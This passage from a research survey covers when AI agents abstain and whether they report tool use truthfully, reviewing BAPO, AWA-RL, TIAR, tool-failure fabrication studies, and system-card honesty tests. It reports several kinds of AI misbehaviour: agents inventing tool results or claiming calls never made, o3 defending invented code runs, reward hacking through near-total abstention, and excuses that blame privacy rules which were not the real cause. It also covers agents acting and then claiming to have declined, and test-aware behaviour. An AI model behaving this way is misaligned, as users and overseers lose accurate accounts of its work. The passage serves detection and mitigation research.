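| Newly discovered risk | Files in a temporary folder carry a "do not delete" label | During the task | 55% |

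Agents did no better on problems visible at the start (45% on average) than on those that appeared later (46%). Liu and colleagues conclude that the kind of problem matters more than its timing. Agents did best when a tool was inadequate or returned an explicit error, which is consistent with the effect of a clear notice from a search tool. They did worst when two sources disagreed. In the three situations that arise during a task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received the information that should have stopped it.

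Across all tasks that called for abstention, agents abstained properly in 59.9% of runs. In 17.8% they held back but did not tell the user why, and in 19.7% they went ahead. In the remaining 2.6% (115 runs), they acted and then claimed to have declined.

Given one request to cancel a flight and rebook, seven models cancelled the flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. An agent that checked the new booking first could have abstained without losing the original ticket. Some late abstention is unavoidable, since an agent can't know that files are protected until it looks at them. The serious mistake is to take an irreversible step before doing a lookup that could rule it out.

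AgentAbstain records whether an agent acted before it abstained, but not how many steps it took after the problem became visible. A separate benchmark, *Agentic Abstention* by Luo, Wen and Wang (2026), measures how quickly agents stop. According to Liu and colleagues, it adapts online-shopping tasks, command-line tasks and questions from AbstentionBench. Some tasks are impossible because of the request, such as one with a false premise, and others because of the environment, such as a shop that doesn't stock the item. Chandradevan and colleagues say it found that agents rarely stop when no answer is available.

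Zhang and colleagues point out that *Agentic Abstention* uses a fixed search limit, which can act as a deadline. An agent that stops on its last permitted step may have recognised that the item is missing, or it may simply have run out of steps. Running the same tasks with two different limits would help distinguish these two cases.

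## Can agents be trained to stop searching and abstain?

Search agents often guess after a failed search because an outcome reward gives "I don't know" a score of 0, the same as a wrong answer. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns more reward on average than abstaining.

Liu and colleagues, who developed the BAPO method, measured how search training that rewards correct answers affects abstention. They gave 80 questions that each require several facts to Qwen2.5 7B and to ReSearch, an agent that other researchers had trained this way from the same model. The prompt told both to say "I don't know" if they could not solve a question. Accuracy was 41.25% for the original model and 51.25% for ReSearch, while the share of "I don't know" replies fell from 18.75% to 3.65%.

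| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before search training | 33 | 32 | 15 |
| After search training | 41 | 36 | 3 |

There were 12 fewer abstentions, 8 more correct answers and 4 more errors. By the rule $c > \lambda w$, this is an improvement if λ is below 2, meaning that an error counts less than twice as much as a correct answer. So abstaining less can be better when the questions have answers.

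The harm is clearer when the evidence is missing. In the EchoSpec experiments, Yang and colleagues deleted the evidence for their test questions and found that 100 steps of training with an outcome reward cut abstention from 47% to between 3% and 14%.

Models without a search tool stop abstaining in the same way. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on Natural Questions with an outcome reward. The model abstained on 32.5% of the questions before training and on none afterwards. Correct answers rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, but wrong answers also rose, from 44.5% to 63.0%.

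### Why a small reward for abstaining can backfire

An obvious remedy is to reward abstention. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention $r$, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above $r$. With $r$ = 0.05, it should abstain only when it is less than 5% sure.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed AWA-RL, tried rewarding abstention in a Qwen2.5 7B agent that had no previous search training. With a reward of 0.05 for abstaining, the trained agent abstained on 99.9% of questions and answered none correctly. Rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 had much the same effect. The same training with no reward for abstaining produced an agent that answered 49.3% of questions correctly, so the agent was capable of learning the task. Abstaining on nearly every question is a case of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers intended.

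The size of the reward made little difference because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can cancel it, as with the search penalties described earlier. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at the Pierce question, with six wrong guesses and two abstentions that earn 0.05 each. The abstentions get an advantage of +1.73 and the guesses −0.58, the same as if the two abstentions had been correct answers earning 1. Yang and colleagues prove that the size of a penalty on wrong answers also cancels out when no attempt is correct.

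Groups of attempts that contain only wrong answers and abstentions are common early in training, when the agent searches badly and rarely succeeds. Gao and colleagues found that these were the most common of the groups that affect abstention. Each one pushes the model towards abstaining. Once the model abstains on every attempt, all the rewards are equal, so it stops learning and cannot recover. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap.

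A model does not always learn to abstain on every question, even when that would earn the full reward. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives a reward of 1 both for a correct answer and for an expression of uncertainty, so a model could earn the maximum by never answering. After this training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA and 27.5% in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. According to the paper, the model can earn the reward with the least change to its behaviour by keeping its confident answers and expressing uncertainty about the rest. Zhang and colleagues had removed GRPO's usual penalty for moving away from the original model, which may have made a collapse into constant abstention more likely.

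Giving the agent a warm start, by first fine-tuning it on 5,000 successful searches by a larger model, also helped. When Zhang and colleagues did this, a fixed reward of 0.2 led the agent to abstain on only 23.9% of questions.

### The 50% threshold

TruthRL, by Wei and colleagues, gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. These rewards correspond to λ = 1, so the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure.

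Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, object that this threshold is the same for easy and hard questions. They propose a reward for abstaining that depends on $\hat{p}$, the share of correct answers among the attempts in which the model did not abstain:

$$R_{\text{abstain}} = 1 - 2\hat{p}$$

An abstention earns $1-2\hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of answers in the group that were right. This is +1 if all were wrong, 0 if half were right, and −1 if all were right. Answering still earns $2\hat{p}-1$ on average, which is higher only when $\hat{p}$ is above 50%. The threshold therefore stays the same, and only how strongly the reward favours one choice over the other changes.

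Changing this reward also affects the training signal for correct answers, because GRPO compares each response's reward with the group's average. In a group with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, $\hat{p}$ is 1/6, so each abstention earns 0.67 instead of 0.

| Method | Advantage, correct | Advantage, abstained | Advantage, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed +1, 0, −1 | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
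| Variable reward | +1.54 | +1.15 | −0.77 |
| TIAR | +2.12 | +1.37 | −0.71 |

The variable reward weakens the training signal from the one correct answer. TIAR avoids this by calculating the advantages from the fixed rewards and then adding $1-2\hat{p}$ to the advantages of the abstentions.

The gain was small. Pan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with and without the adjustment and tested both versions on the 31 parts of AbstentionBench. TIAR did better on 17 of them by abstention F1, which penalises both missed and unnecessary abstentions, and was more accurate on 11 of the 24 that measure accuracy. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance could explain the difference. None of the experiments used live search.

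Changing the threshold requires a different formula. Pan and colleagues mention an earlier method in which the user chooses a risk level $t$ between 0 and 1, and an abstention earns $2t-1$. The model should then answer when its confidence exceeds $t$, so a user with λ = 3 would set $t$ at 0.75.

### How BAPO limits the reward

BAPO trains search agents, and it rewards abstention only under certain conditions. For each training question, it works as follows:

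1. The agent makes eight attempts, each with up to three searches. Its instructions tell it to say "I don't know" if it cannot solve the question.
2. Each attempt gets a reward for how closely its answer matches the correct one, or −1 if it breaks the required format.
3. If no attempt is correct, every "I don't know" in the group earns 0.5. If any attempt is correct, abstaining earns nothing.
4. Early in training, the program suspends the reward for abstaining, so that the agent learns to search first. It restores the reward only when fewer than 5% of replies are abstentions.
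5. When the validation score has not improved for five steps, the second stage begins and the reward applies in full. If a group has neither a correct answer nor an abstention, the agent tries again, up to 24 attempts in all.
6. Even in the second stage, the program withholds the reward if the eight attempts gave four or more different answers, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the agent is still exploring.

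As written, the third step can fail to reward abstaining even when every attempt is wrong. The formula allows that reward only if no attempt earned any credit, but the reward for correctness measures shared characters, so "Sutherland" would earn partial credit when the answer is "Alda". The researchers' code presumably uses a stricter test of correctness.

Disagreement among a model's answers is a common sign that it does not know, as methods based on repeated sampling assume. The sixth step may therefore withhold the reward on questions where the model should abstain. The table of results for a 3-billion-parameter model, averaged over four sets of questions, shows that removing this step made little difference.

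| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 45.1% | 54.9% | 0% |
| BAPO | 44.8% | 38.4% | 16.8% |
| BAPO without step 6 | 43.3% | 36.3% | 20.4% |
| BAPO without steps 4 and 6 | 37.8% | 27.0% | 35.2% |
| Fixed reward of 0.5 for every abstention | 30.6% | 16.3% | 53.1% |

An agent trained with BAPO made 16.5 fewer errors and gave 0.3 fewer correct answers per 100 questions than one trained only for correct answers. Liu and colleagues describe the behavior of the agent trained with the fixed reward as reward hacking, because it abstained so often and had the lowest reliability score of the BAPO variants. But that agent scores higher than BAPO whenever λ is above about 0.64. At λ = 1, it scores 14.3 per 100 questions and BAPO scores 6.4.

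BAPO's own reward calls for much less caution. Suppose that seven attempts answer with probability $p$ of being right, and the eighth has to choose. Answering earns $p$ on average. Abstaining earns 0.5 only if the other seven all fail, or

$$0.5\,(1-p)^7$$

The two are equal when $p$ is about 15%, which corresponds to λ = 0.18. This calculation leaves out how GRPO rescales rewards, but it suggests why BAPO loses so few correct answers and still makes many errors.

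The 5% floor in the fourth step matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the agent sometimes shows. When Liu and colleagues removed the floor, the agent stopped abstaining in the first stage and never started again. Its accuracy was 40.7%, compared with 45.1% for the agent trained only for correct answers, although neither ever abstained. Part of that gap may be variation between runs, so differences of a few points in these tests are weak evidence.

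On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets, the 7-billion-parameter BAPO agent got 29.5% right, the same as when the model was trained only for correct answers. Its precision implies that it turned wrong answers into abstentions on 24% of the questions, but it still answered 46.5% wrongly.

To check whether agents trained with BAPO abstained on the right questions, Liu and colleagues had the agent trained only for correct answers try each skipped question five times. For the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, that agent failed all five times on 76.7% of the skipped questions. It succeeded at least once on the other 23.3%, so the BAPO agents had abstained on some answerable questions.

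One test question was where the director of the film *Winds of the Pampas* was born. The searches returned nothing about the film. The 14-billion-parameter agent trained only for correct answers found a page about an Argentine director, Ralph Pappier, assumed he had made the film, and answered Shanghai, where Pappier was born. The BAPO agent found only other films set on the pampas and replied that it did not know.

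### How AWA-RL adjusts the reward to each question

AWA-RL sets a different reward for each question, based on how well the agent can already answer it. Before the main training, Zhang and colleagues run an agent that never abstains on every training question and record its success rate $p$, with a minimum of 0.05. The base reward for abstaining is

$$R_{\text{base}} = 1 - p^{\gamma}$$

The exponent γ, called the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. A lower γ reduces the reward and so encourages the agent to try. This is meant to offset the fact that abstaining takes less work than searching.

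| Success rate | Base reward, γ = 1 | Base reward, γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.04 |

A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so answering is better than abstaining when $p$, the probability of being correct, is above the base reward. The threshold is 50% with γ = 1 and about 25% with γ = 0.2. The 25% threshold corresponds to λ = 0.33.

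The batch correction then compares how often the agent abstains with how often the formula expects it to. The expected rate μ is the average base reward over the questions in the batch. If the actual rate $m$ is higher, the reward moves towards −1 by the fraction

$$\frac{m-\mu}{1-\mu}$$

If $m$ is lower than μ, the reward moves towards +1 by the fraction $(\mu-m)/\mu$. Suppose the expected rate is 30% and a question's base reward is 0.28. If the agent abstains half the time, the reward falls to −0.09, so abstaining earns less than a wrong answer. If it abstains 15% of the time, the reward rises to 0.64. The program averages the difference over recent steps and rounds it, so random variation between batches does not move the reward.

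This correction counters the abstention trap because the reward for abstaining turns negative before the agent reaches the point of abstaining on every question. Without a warm start, AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 produced an agent that answered 45.9% of questions correctly and abstained on 24.6%, whereas a fixed reward of 0.05 had led to a complete collapse.

The next table shows the agents that had a warm start, averaged over HotPotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue.

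| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed, 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Fixed, 0.4 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% |
| Fixed, 0.8 | 42.6% | 13.3% | 44.1% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% |

Zhang and colleagues consider γ = 0.2 the best setting because it has the highest RA-F1. Compared with no reward for abstaining, this setting lowered the share of correct answers from 55.2% to 52.9% and the share of wrong answers from 43.6% to 27.9%. That is 2.3 fewer correct answers and 15.7 fewer errors per 100 questions, a net gain when λ is above about 0.15. The agent also made about as many errors as the one trained with a fixed reward of 0.2 but gave 4 more correct answers.

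A more cautious agent is better when errors do more harm (higher λ). The agent trained with a fixed reward of 0.4 beats AWA-RL's preferred setting when λ is above 0.7. At λ = 1, AWA-RL with γ = 1 scores 29.9 and the agent with a fixed reward of 0.8 scores 29.3, so AWA-RL's adjustments for each question add little. At λ = 3, the agent with a fixed reward of 0.8 scores 2.7, barely above the 0 for always abstaining, and both AWA-RL agents in the table score below 0.

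The γ = 0.2 agent learned to abstain more often, but the average also hides that it abstained less on MuSiQue than on the easier 2WikiMultihopQA. On MuSiQue, it got 39.5% of questions right and 46.8% wrong, and abstained on only 13.7%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it abstained on 34.1%, and its correct answers fell from 59.1% to 50.8%.

### Adding refusals to the training data

Developers could change the training examples instead of designing a reward. Zhang and colleagues added examples of abstention to the warm-start data, making up 10%, 20% or 30% of it. The agent then abstained on 10.9%, 13.1% and 10.7% of the test questions, respectively, so tripling the share of examples had almost no effect.

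Liu and colleagues got the opposite result with a similar method. They fine-tuned an agent on its own correct attempts and, for questions it never got right, on its "I don't know" replies. On HotPotQA, its accuracy and precision imply that it abstained on 64% of the questions. It got 24.5% right, compared with 52.5% for the original model when it was allowed to abstain.

Zhang and colleagues also mixed unanswerable questions into reinforcement learning with an ordinary outcome reward.

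| Unanswerable share of training | Correct, no warm start | Abstained, no warm start | Correct, warm start | Abstained, warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.2% | 0.5% | 54.4% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 48.3% | 6.0% | 54.5% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 42.5% | 29.3% | 55.1% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 52.2% | 55.7% | 1.8% |

Without a warm start, training with a 20% share of unanswerable questions gave results close to AWA-RL's, but raising or lowering that share by 10 percentage points changed the agent's behaviour drastically. After a warm start, the agent did not learn to abstain on the unanswerable questions. The warm-start examples had all ended in successful answers, so the agent probably tried abstaining too rarely for the reward to strengthen it, as happened when BAPO had no 5% floor.

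### Failure is not the same as missing evidence

BAPO treats a question as beyond the agent's reach if no attempt succeeds. That can happen because the collection lacks the answer, but also because the agent wrote poor queries, misread a passage or was unlucky. An agent with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row and an 8% chance of failing 24 times in a row. Extra attempts reduce this mistake but increase the chance of a lucky guess, and a single one cancels the reward for abstaining. On a yes-or-no question, eight random guesses have only a 1 in 256 chance of all being wrong, so an agent with no evidence would almost never learn to abstain.

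The reference answer may also be wrong. The dataset gives "Italian" as the birthplace of the director of *Winds of the Pampas*, so an agent that found the right town could still be marked wrong.

Unlike BAPO, AWA-RL excluded questions that the agent had failed in every trial attempt. Zhang and colleagues removed these, along with questions it always got right, because training on either kind with GRPO does little to improve the agent's answers. The agent therefore learned to abstain on questions that it could sometimes answer, and had little practice with questions that it could not.

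The rewards for abstaining also do not depend on how much the agent searched first. Under BAPO, "I don't know" earns 0.5 whether the agent gives up at once or after three searches. AWA-RL has a separate reward for citing passages that contain the necessary facts, which should favour agents that search first. In one AWA-RL run, the agent was asked for the total length of highways in the city where China's Yongle emperor received a guest. After six searches, it had identified the city as Nanjing and found its highway density but not the total length. It considered an estimate of 210 miles, then replied that it did not have enough information and said which figure was missing.

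Both methods have been tested only in narrow settings. BAPO's agents had 3 to 14 billion parameters, and AWA-RL's had 7 billion. The agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and every question had an answer, so these results do not show how often the agents would abstain when no answer exists.

Yang and colleagues tested the released AWA-RL agent on questions whose evidence they had deleted, and it abstained on none of them. It apparently never abstained on ordinary questions in their tests either, which conflicts with the 19.2% abstention rate that Zhang and colleagues report. The released version may have used a different setting, or the test may not have detected the agent's phrase for abstaining.

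EchoSpec's training deletes the evidence for some questions, so missing evidence does not have to be inferred from failure. Even so, its Qwen2.5 7B agent abstained on 27.8% of test questions when the evidence was there, not far below the 37.6% when it was missing. The gap was wider for Llama 3.1 8B, which abstained on 25.0% with the evidence and 52.5% without it.

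## Do models report their searches and tool calls truthfully?

An agent that has learned when to stop searching still has to tell the user what it did. Most users see only the reply, not the tool calls. Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant for an account balance, which the model can find only by calling the bank's account service. The table shows four ways the reply could misreport the lookup.

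| Failure | What happened | What the customer reads |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a call never made | The model made no call | "I checked the account, and the balance is $4,182.30." |
| Inventing a result for a failed call | The call timed out | "The current balance is $4,182.30." |
| Relaying an unusable result as a value | The service returned an empty field | "The balance is $0." |
| Giving a false reason for declining | The service returned unreadable text | "I am not able to access account balances." |

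Searching is useful because it makes an answer more likely to be right. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time after a search but only 30% of the time from memory. With an error penalty of λ = 3, a user should accept an answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right, which means accepting answers based on a search and rejecting those from memory. A user who wrongly believes that the model searched, or that its failed search succeeded, will accept an answer that is wrong 70% of the time.

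If the assistant relays an unusable result, it makes an error where it should have abstained, because a customer who reads "$0" can't tell that the service returned nothing. If it declines but gives a false reason, the customer doesn't get a wrong balance, and the response would count as an ordinary abstention under every measure described earlier. But a customer who believes the assistant has no access to balances has no reason to try again, and the bank gets no sign that its service is broken.

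### When the tool returns nothing usable

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) tested what models report after a tool call fails. Its 1,024 questions ask for exact values from 16 kinds of fictional internal system, including bank accounts, flights and medical results, so no model could know the answers from memory. The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to call the tool on its first turn and could call it again on the next two. Every call returned the same unusable reply. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then compared the final answer with the tool's description and reply.

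The main results cover 688 of the questions and exclude the other 336, which asked for something outside the tool's stated purpose. A model that said it could not look that up was telling the truth, but the judge had marked such replies as false. A human annotator rejected all ten such verdicts in a sample.

The prompt instructed the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned. The model misreported the outcome on 97 of 688 questions (14.1%). It stated a value in 96 of these and gave a false reason for declining to answer in the other. The table breaks the rate down by type of failure, with 86 questions in each row. The middle column shows results from a prompt without the instruction to rely on the tool.

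| What the tool returned | Neutral prompt | Prompt to rely on the tool |
|---|---|---|
| "OK", with the value redacted | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| "OK", with corrupted text | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| "OK", with outdated or expired data | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| "OK", without the required field | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| "OK", but empty | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| "OK", but cut off before the value | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| Server error | 1.2% | 0% |
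| Timeout | 1.2% | 0% |

When the tool signalled an error, the model that had been told to rely on it reported the failure honestly every time. This fits the earlier finding that a clear notice made several search agents abstain far more often. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the rate depends almost entirely on the signal. But across the six kinds of unsignalled failure, the rate ranged from 3.5% to 45.3%, with an average of 18.8%, so what the tool returns in place of the answer also matters a great deal.

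The 14.1% figure may overstate how often a reader would be deceived. Sethi and colleagues count a reply as fabrication whether it invents a plausible balance or gives the balance as "#Zx!!". A person would probably notice the corrupted value, though a program reading the reply might not. Redacted and corrupted values, which the model could repeat, account for 59 of the 97 cases.

A short addition to the prompt cut misreports from 97 to 6, or 0.87%. It requires the model to begin with a line giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED, and it lists what counts as failure, such as empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text. Adding an instruction to check the result, without a failure option, cut the rate only to 6.5%, and replacing the instruction to rely on the tool with one to check its result cut it to 4.5%. Sethi and colleagues attribute the difference to giving the model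 a named alternative to answering. The list of failures may also have helped, since it covers most of the kinds of failure used in the test.

Every tool reply in the benchmark was unusable, so a model that wrote FAILED every time would have had a perfect score. The test therefore doesn't show how often the status line would make a model over-abstain by rejecting a good result. A missing status line is also informative, because 46% to 49% of the model replies that left it out contained a false value.

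Sethi and colleagues also examined the prompts that come with nine agent frameworks, which are ready-made software for running agents. None of the prompts included instructions for what to do when a tool fails. With three of these prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash misreported between 12.1% and 24.7% of failures. Adding the status line lowered the rate for all three, but the rates were still higher than in the main test.

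| Framework prompt | Without the status line | With the status line |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI (half of the domains) | 28.3% | 6.1% |
| LlamaIndex | 13.4% | 3.6% |
| smolagents | 12.1% | 5.8% |

Three other models, a smaller Gemini and two versions of GPT-OSS, also fabricated more often, by 6 to 17 percentage points, when told to rely on the tool. Telling them to check the result reduced fabrication in all three, but the effect was statistically significant in only two. All the tools were simulated. The judge came from the same family as the main model, and one person checked its labels on a sample of 30 replies.

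### Blaming a rule that does not exist

False reasons for declining were rare in these tests, appearing in at most 1.7% of replies. Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, found that safety language in the prompt can make them more common. Four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, handled 30 routine requests with tools that returned empty or malformed data but reported success. With a neutral prompt, 1 of 396 usable replies gave a false reason. When Singh added an instruction to prioritise privacy and not share restricted information, 15 of 380 replies did, nine of them about medical records. Asked for a patient's allergy history, one model said that "privacy and security protocols" prevented it from accessing the records, but the tool had returned nothing usable.

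Singh's tools always failed, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have shared the records if they had received them. If a model would have withheld the records anyway, the reason it gave was at least partly true.

Singh also classifies 56.6% of the replies under the neutral prompt as fabrications. These include replies such as "there is no profile data available", which describe an empty result fairly accurately, so the figure is not comparable with the 14.1% that Sethi and colleagues report.

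### Results from calls that never ran

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 models with simulated calendar, weather and medical tools. A run counted as fabricated if the model received no tool output but still claimed a result or an action that required a tool. By a rule-based count, the fabrication rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes 3 8B. These rates are lower bounds, because the rule misses about a third of the cases that a judge model flags. GPT-4o's 0% comes from only 50 runs.

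Much of this came from the software that ran the test, as the steps of a typical failure show:

1. The prompt tells the model to request a tool in an "Action" line and to finish with a "Final Answer" line.
2. The model writes the action, at which point the software should interrupt it and run the tool.
3. The software has no rule for stopping there, so the model keeps writing and adds a final answer with the result that it expects.
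4. The software gives priority to a final answer. It finds one, ends the run and never executes the call.

In 462 of the 469 runs where the nine commercial models made no tool call, the model had requested the tool but the software discarded the request. Qwen2.5-14B made calls in 93.5% of runs instead of 61% when it used native function calling, an interface built for tool requests.

The interface cannot be the whole explanation, because models that used the same software behaved very differently. The next table shows how often no call ran and, separately, what the model then wrote. Its counts come from a judge model and are higher than the rule-based counts.

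| Model | Runs without a call | Share of those with a fabricated result | Fabricated, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95% | 69% | 65.5% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 63% | 77% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 24% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15% | 93% | 14.0% |

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini fabricated results at almost the same overall rate. GPT-4o-mini often ended a run without making a call, but it usually did not claim a result. GPT-4.1-mini rarely ended a run without a call, but when it did, it almost always made up a result. Better software would mainly reduce the number of runs without a call. The share of those runs that end in a fabricated result is better evidence about the model itself, although a model that makes up a result just after writing a request may only be continuing the expected transcript.

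Simulated tools do not seem to have caused the fabrication. In a separate test, four OpenAI models each attempted 80 tasks with simulated tools and again with real ones. They fabricated results in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% of runs with real ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Claims of unperformed work in deployed models

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published an early documented case in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. The researchers gave o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, no means of running code, yet it often claimed to have run Python programs. Since it had no tool to call, software dropping its requests could not explain these claims. When the researchers questioned the claims, o3 made up more details to defend them. In one conversation, it said that it had done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT.

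Developers now test whether models report their work truthfully and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two such tests. One uses coding tasks and counts misleading final reports, such as false claims that the model completed an action, verified its work or has work still running in the background. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol gave misleading reports four times as often as Astra. The other test sets a task that would normally require a search but makes the search tool unavailable. Sol failed to acknowledge the missing tool in its final message ten times as often as Astra did.

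The ratios suggest progress, but they don't show how often Astra misleads users. A tenfold difference could mean 50% versus 5%, or 1% versus 0.1%. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions that discourage it in its own products, so the underlying rates would not apply to ordinary use either. The search test also counts silence as a failure, so a model can fail by answering from memory without claiming to have searched.

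A broader comparison replayed 54,218 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. A monitoring model flagged lower-severity misbehaviour in 13.6% of Astra's runs and 19.5% of Sol's. Overclaiming success is a typical example, but the figures also cover other misbehaviour. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so its lower rate of misbehaviour may partly reflect behaviour specific to tests.

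OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking includes a test called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", named after a behaviour found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. *Section 4a*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists large reductions in invented inputs and in misleading claims about the model's actions.

### Why models make false reports

Training rewards may be one cause of false claims about tool use. Transluce suggested that if the people who rate a model's replies can't see whether a tool ran, a convincing claim to have used it may earn a higher reward. In Gurram's work, three annotators judged 100 replies against short task descriptions, without the true results. In eight cases, the majority accepted a plausible answer from an agent that had run no tool. A text-matching score marked 63.4% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's replies correct, whereas a program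 that checked the calls and the true values accepted only 5.6%. A model trained on that text-matching score would be rewarded for many invented results.

This evidence is about marking rather than training. Neither Transluce nor Gurram compared a model trained with a reward that checked the tool log with one trained without that check, so their results don't show how much fabrication comes from rewards.

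An outcome reward that checks answers against the correct one gives a weaker incentive to fabricate, because inventing a result raises the reward only if the result is sometimes right. An invented result will often be right for a yes-or-no question but almost never for an account balance. A model trained with such a reward could still invent balances if it carries over a habit of guessing from easier questions. Search-R1's false claims about its search results, mentioned earlier, may be an example.

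A model may also lack the information it needs to report truthfully. Transluce pointed out that OpenAI's reasoning models do not receive their earlier reasoning on later turns. If a user asks how the model reached an earlier answer, the model has to reconstruct the steps and may describe some that never happened.

Prompts that require an answer also contribute, but not consistently. CrewAI's prompt, the most forceful in requiring a final answer, produced the highest rate of those Sethi and colleagues tested. But a stricter version of their own instruction to rely on the tool had a slightly lower rate than the ordinary version (12.1% versus 14.1%).

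### Checking claims against the record

The simplest remedy for invented calls is to show users the surrounding software's log of tool calls. If the model claims it searched but the log contains no search, the claim is false. But users have to check the log, and even when a call is real, its result may not support the answer. The calculator calls in OpenAI's test were presumably real, so a log that recorded only that some tool had run would not have exposed the problem.

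A program can compare a model's answer with the log of its tool calls. Gurram's rule flags an answer that asserts a tool result when the log contains no tool output. A judge model agreed with about 96% of the rule's flags. Gurram also cites *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), which proposes signed receipts for tool calls so that a program can detect references to calls that never took place.

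Checking the values in an answer is harder. Gurram tested a monitor that withheld an answer if a second tool error occurred or if the answer contained a number that appeared in no tool result. On 475 tasks with checkable answers, it withheld 186 of GPT-4o-mini's replies. In a separate run without the monitor, the model answered 100 of those 186 tasks wrongly, whereas withholding 186 replies at random would have caught about 130 errors. Variation between the two runs explains part of the shortfall, but the number check also wrongly flagged list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported values.

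Developers can require each number to come from a tool instead of searching finished text for unsupported numbers. *PEN-STACK* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) applies this requirement to software that helps plan gene insertions into human DNA. Each tool returns a value with a record of its origin, or an explicit "known-unknown" if it cannot. The researchers gave three models 40 design tasks that together required 240 quantities only a tool could calculate.

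| Condition | Invented quantities, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| No tools, ordinary prompt | 97% to 100%, depending on the model |
| No tools, warned not to invent | 0 for two models, 5 for the smallest |
| With the tools | 0 for all three models |

With the tools, the two larger models obtained 81% and 84% of the quantities through a call, but the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, obtained only 27%. The method prevented invented values but did not enable the smallest model to find the real ones, so that model covered fewer quantities. The method also does not show that the tools' values are correct, because it counts a number as supported if a tool call produced it.

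Tool outputs, like model replies, can include an explicit failure state. Sethi and colleagues suggest converting silent failures into error messages before the model sees them, though they did not test this. A program could easily recognise an empty field or a redaction mark. Recognising outdated data would require a reliable date, and recognising irrelevant search results would require the imperfect detectors described earlier.

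Training might reduce the problem without relying on a particular prompt or interface. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that the best honesty techniques it studied involved fine-tuning on general anti-deception data and prompts that encourage honesty. That work covered statements that a model believes to be false. The techniques might work less well when a model fills in an expected tool result, because the model may have no internal indication that the result is false.

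Trainers usually have the tool log, so they could penalize replies that claim a call or value missing from the log. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes throughout training, from the initial data to the grading in reinforcement learning, so the effect of any single penalty is unknown. Such a penalty would also need an accurate detector. Gurram's rule missed about a third of the fabricated results that the judge model found, and a model trained against it could learn to word its claims in ways the rule misses.
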